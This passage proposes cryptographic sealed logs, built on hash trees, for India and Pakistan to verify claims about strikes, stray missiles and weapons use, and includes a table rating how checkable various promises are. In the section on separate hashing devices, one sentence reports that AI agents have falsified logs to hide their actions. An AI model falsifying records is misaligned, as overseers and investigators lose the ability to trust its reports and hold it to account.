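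Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed sealing a record of every remotely controlled attack in this way. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, showed how a state could reveal one entry from a sealed list while keeping the rest secret. They designed their method for North Korean nuclear sites. India and Pakistan could combine the two ideas. The zones and times below are illustrative.

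1. Each army divides the area facing the other into 64 zones and writes one record for each zone every 15 minutes. Most records say "nothing to report". In four hours this produces 64 × 16 = 1,024 records.
2. A computer adds a new random number to each record and hashes it.
3. The computer joins the 1,024 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the top hash.
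4. The army sends the top hash to the other side at a fixed time. The other side returns a signed receipt and a random number of its own, which the army must include in every record of the next batch.
5. After an incident, the army reveals the relevant record, its random number and ten further hashes. The other side uses these to recalculate the top hash and compares it with the one it already holds.

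A smaller batch of four records, A, B, C and D, shows why ten hashes are enough. The computer hashes each record, combines the hashes of A and B, does the same for C and D, and then combines the two results into the top hash. To prove that C was in the batch, the army reveals C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The other side hashes C, combines that with the hash of D, and combines the result with the hash for A and B. If this matches the top hash, C was in the batch.

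Each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so four records need two hashes (2² = 4) and 1,024 records need ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A tree of just over a million records would need twenty.

The two armies do not have to trust the same hash function. Philippe and colleagues explain that two sides can each choose a function and combine them, so that the result stays secure if either function does. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes software that combines American and Russian functions this way.

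In the missile accident of March 2022, Pakistani radar detected the missile at 13:43 UTC. If the lodging times had been 12:00 and 16:00, the record for the quarter-hour that included the detection would have contained the random number Pakistan sent at 12:00, and Pakistan would have received the top hash at 16:00. Pakistan would then have known that the record was completed between those times and had not been altered since.

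The army would still have had more than two hours to write a convenient version. Sending a top hash every 15 minutes would greatly reduce that time. If each batch held 64 records, the proof would need only six hashes.

A device separate from the weapon's software should compute the hashes, because AI agents have falsified logs to hide their actions. Gubrud and Altmann call their version a "glass box" because both sides would know exactly how it worked. One box would be at the operator's console and another on the weapon. If the weapon's box received the console's hash immediately after an attack, that would show the console and weapon were in contact at the time. A loitering munition's box would not survive the attack, so Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the console first.

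### What the log proves and what it leaves open

A matching hash proves that the record existed when the army lodged the top hash and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot prove that the record was true, because an officer may have pressed "approve" without looking, or someone may have edited the radar data before the computer hashed it.

Perry argues that keeping a false second set of warhead records would be risky, because the state could lose track of its own weapons and foreign intelligence might notice the contradictions. This argument is weaker for a log of drone launches, because an army could falsify one entry without losing track of anything. But the army would still need the true version for its own inquiry, and keeping both versions would increase the risk of a leak.

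An army might leave out an embarrassing event. Philippe and colleagues prevent this by giving every point on a map its own place in the tree, even if nothing is there. Their grid of North Korea has 151,200 points for an expected 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the point, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared anything there.

In the example above, each zone has a separate record for every quarter-hour. Pakistan could name a missile's launch zone and time, and India would have to open that record or openly refuse. If the record contained "nothing to report", Pakistan would have evidence that the log was false. This check would not catch an officer who reported the launch but left out a warning he had overruled.

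**Invented entries.** A dishonest army might lodge two accounts of the same event, one calling it an ordered strike and the other an accident, and later open whichever suited it. The fixed places prevent this too, because each place holds only one record and the ten hashes show which place it is. But an army that planned an attack could still seal a false accident report at the correct time. The other side's random number would stop it from completing the report days in advance, but it could still do so on the day of the attack. Only outside evidence, such as radar tracks or intercepted orders, could expose the false report.

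If an army wrote a record only when something happened, a busy day would produce a bigger tree and a longer proof. The other side could infer from a proof with eleven hashes instead of ten that there had been more than 1,024 records, which might suggest preparations for an attack. The army therefore adds blank records to keep the total constant.

The random number in each record hides whether the record is blank. One of the ten hashes belongs to a neighbouring record, and without the random number the other side could hash the words "nothing to report" and check for a match. For the same reason, hashes should go out at fixed times, even on quiet days. Neither side should treat a late hash or an unanswered call as a signal.

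An army could also seal each field of a record separately, so that it could reveal when an officer approved a strike while keeping the sensor image secret. Perry's system goes further by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. An army could perhaps use one to prove that every strike record named an approving officer.

This technology has been partly tested. Perry and his co-author have published their code, and a team that included them showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Altmann says armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so sealing the records should add little cost. He also says the glass boxes still need development and testing, and researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

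India and Pakistan could begin with a test on a month of invented records. They would exchange top hashes and ask each other to open a few entries. A failed test would reveal a software fault without exposing a real operation.

### Who examines the opened records

A third party could hold the hashes, confirm that an opened record matches them, or read secret records and report a conclusion. The first two jobs expose almost nothing. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could do both as part of a confidence-building measure, before any treaty exists.

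India would probably object even to this limited role, because it insists on dealing with Pakistan bilaterally. The two armies could instead hold each other's hashes and sign receipts, without an intermediary. If they feared later disputes over what either had sent, they could publish the top hashes, which reveal nothing by themselves.

The third job is harder to replace. Software can confirm that a record has not changed, but someone must judge whether the record is true and whether it shows a breach. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of agreements that code would carry out automatically, concludes that automated enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party would still have to arbitrate. An outside engineer might read both sides' records and answer one agreed question, such as whether an operator had sent a launch command. The two governments would first have to agree on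 the engineer, and each would worry that the records might reach another country's intelligence service.

A joint inquiry could learn more than either side could alone, because each has evidence the other lacks. After the 2022 missile accident, Pakistan had the wreckage and part of the radar track, while India had the launcher, the crew and the records. Together they might have settled whether the missile came from near Ambala or Sirsa, and why it turned.

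The two sides could limit the inquiry to a meeting of four or five investigators from each country, with no visit to a missile base. The side that was hit would bring photographs of the wreckage and the track. The side that fired would open the agreed fields of its sealed log and bring written answers from its crew to questions the other side had sent in advance. Baker and colleagues consider interviews a relatively simple way to uncover inconsistencies but caution that people may lie successfully. False answers are even easier to prepare in writing than for an interview.

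Both sides would reveal sensitive information. A full radar track would show India where Pakistan's radars first detected a missile and where they missed it. The launch records would reveal Indian crew procedures to Pakistan. Each side could withhold a field if it explained why, but a country that withheld most of them would gain little credibility by attending.

The investigators should publish only the findings they agree on and list the questions they could not settle. India might find this easier to accept than the open-ended joint investigation Pakistan requested in 2022, but it would still have to let Pakistani officers join an inquiry into its own mistake. India could start a sealed log by itself, without that concession, and decide after an accident what to open.

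### Which promises the two sides could check

The table covers promises and statements that India and Pakistan might make to each other. The judgements in the last column assume that each side keeps sealed logs and lets the other choose a record to be opened.

| Promise or statement | Best available check | What would remain unproved | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will give notice of missile tests." | Radar, satellites and warnings to pilots and ships | Whether a side misses some tests at sea | Fairly strong |
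| "We will report a stray weapon promptly." | Compare the time of the message with the radar track | When the sender first knew; small drones may escape radar | Fairly strong |
| "No other weapon is coming." | Watch the radar for the next half hour | What the sender plans after that | Fairly strong, but brief |
| "We did not order this launch." | Sealed log, wreckage and any intercepted orders | Whether someone gave a spoken order or wrote a false record | Moderate at best |
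| "An officer approved this strike." | Sealed log from the console and the weapon | Whether the officer thought about it | Moderate for the approval, weak for the judgement |
| "We recheck old target data." | After a mistaken strike, open the record of the last check | Whether the army checks its other targets | Weak |
| "Our air defences pause before widening their targets." | Sealed log of changes in firing mode, and reaction times | What the software would do in a different attack | Weak |
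| "We do not use fully autonomous weapons." | Wreckage, behaviour in the air and sealed logs | Whether other weapons have a hidden setting | Weak |
| "We will stay out of networks near nuclear command." | Each side's own search for intruders | Who was responsible, and what the search missed | Very weak |
| "Only people will decide to use nuclear weapons." | Public doctrine and ordinary intelligence | How the command system would work in a war | Almost none |
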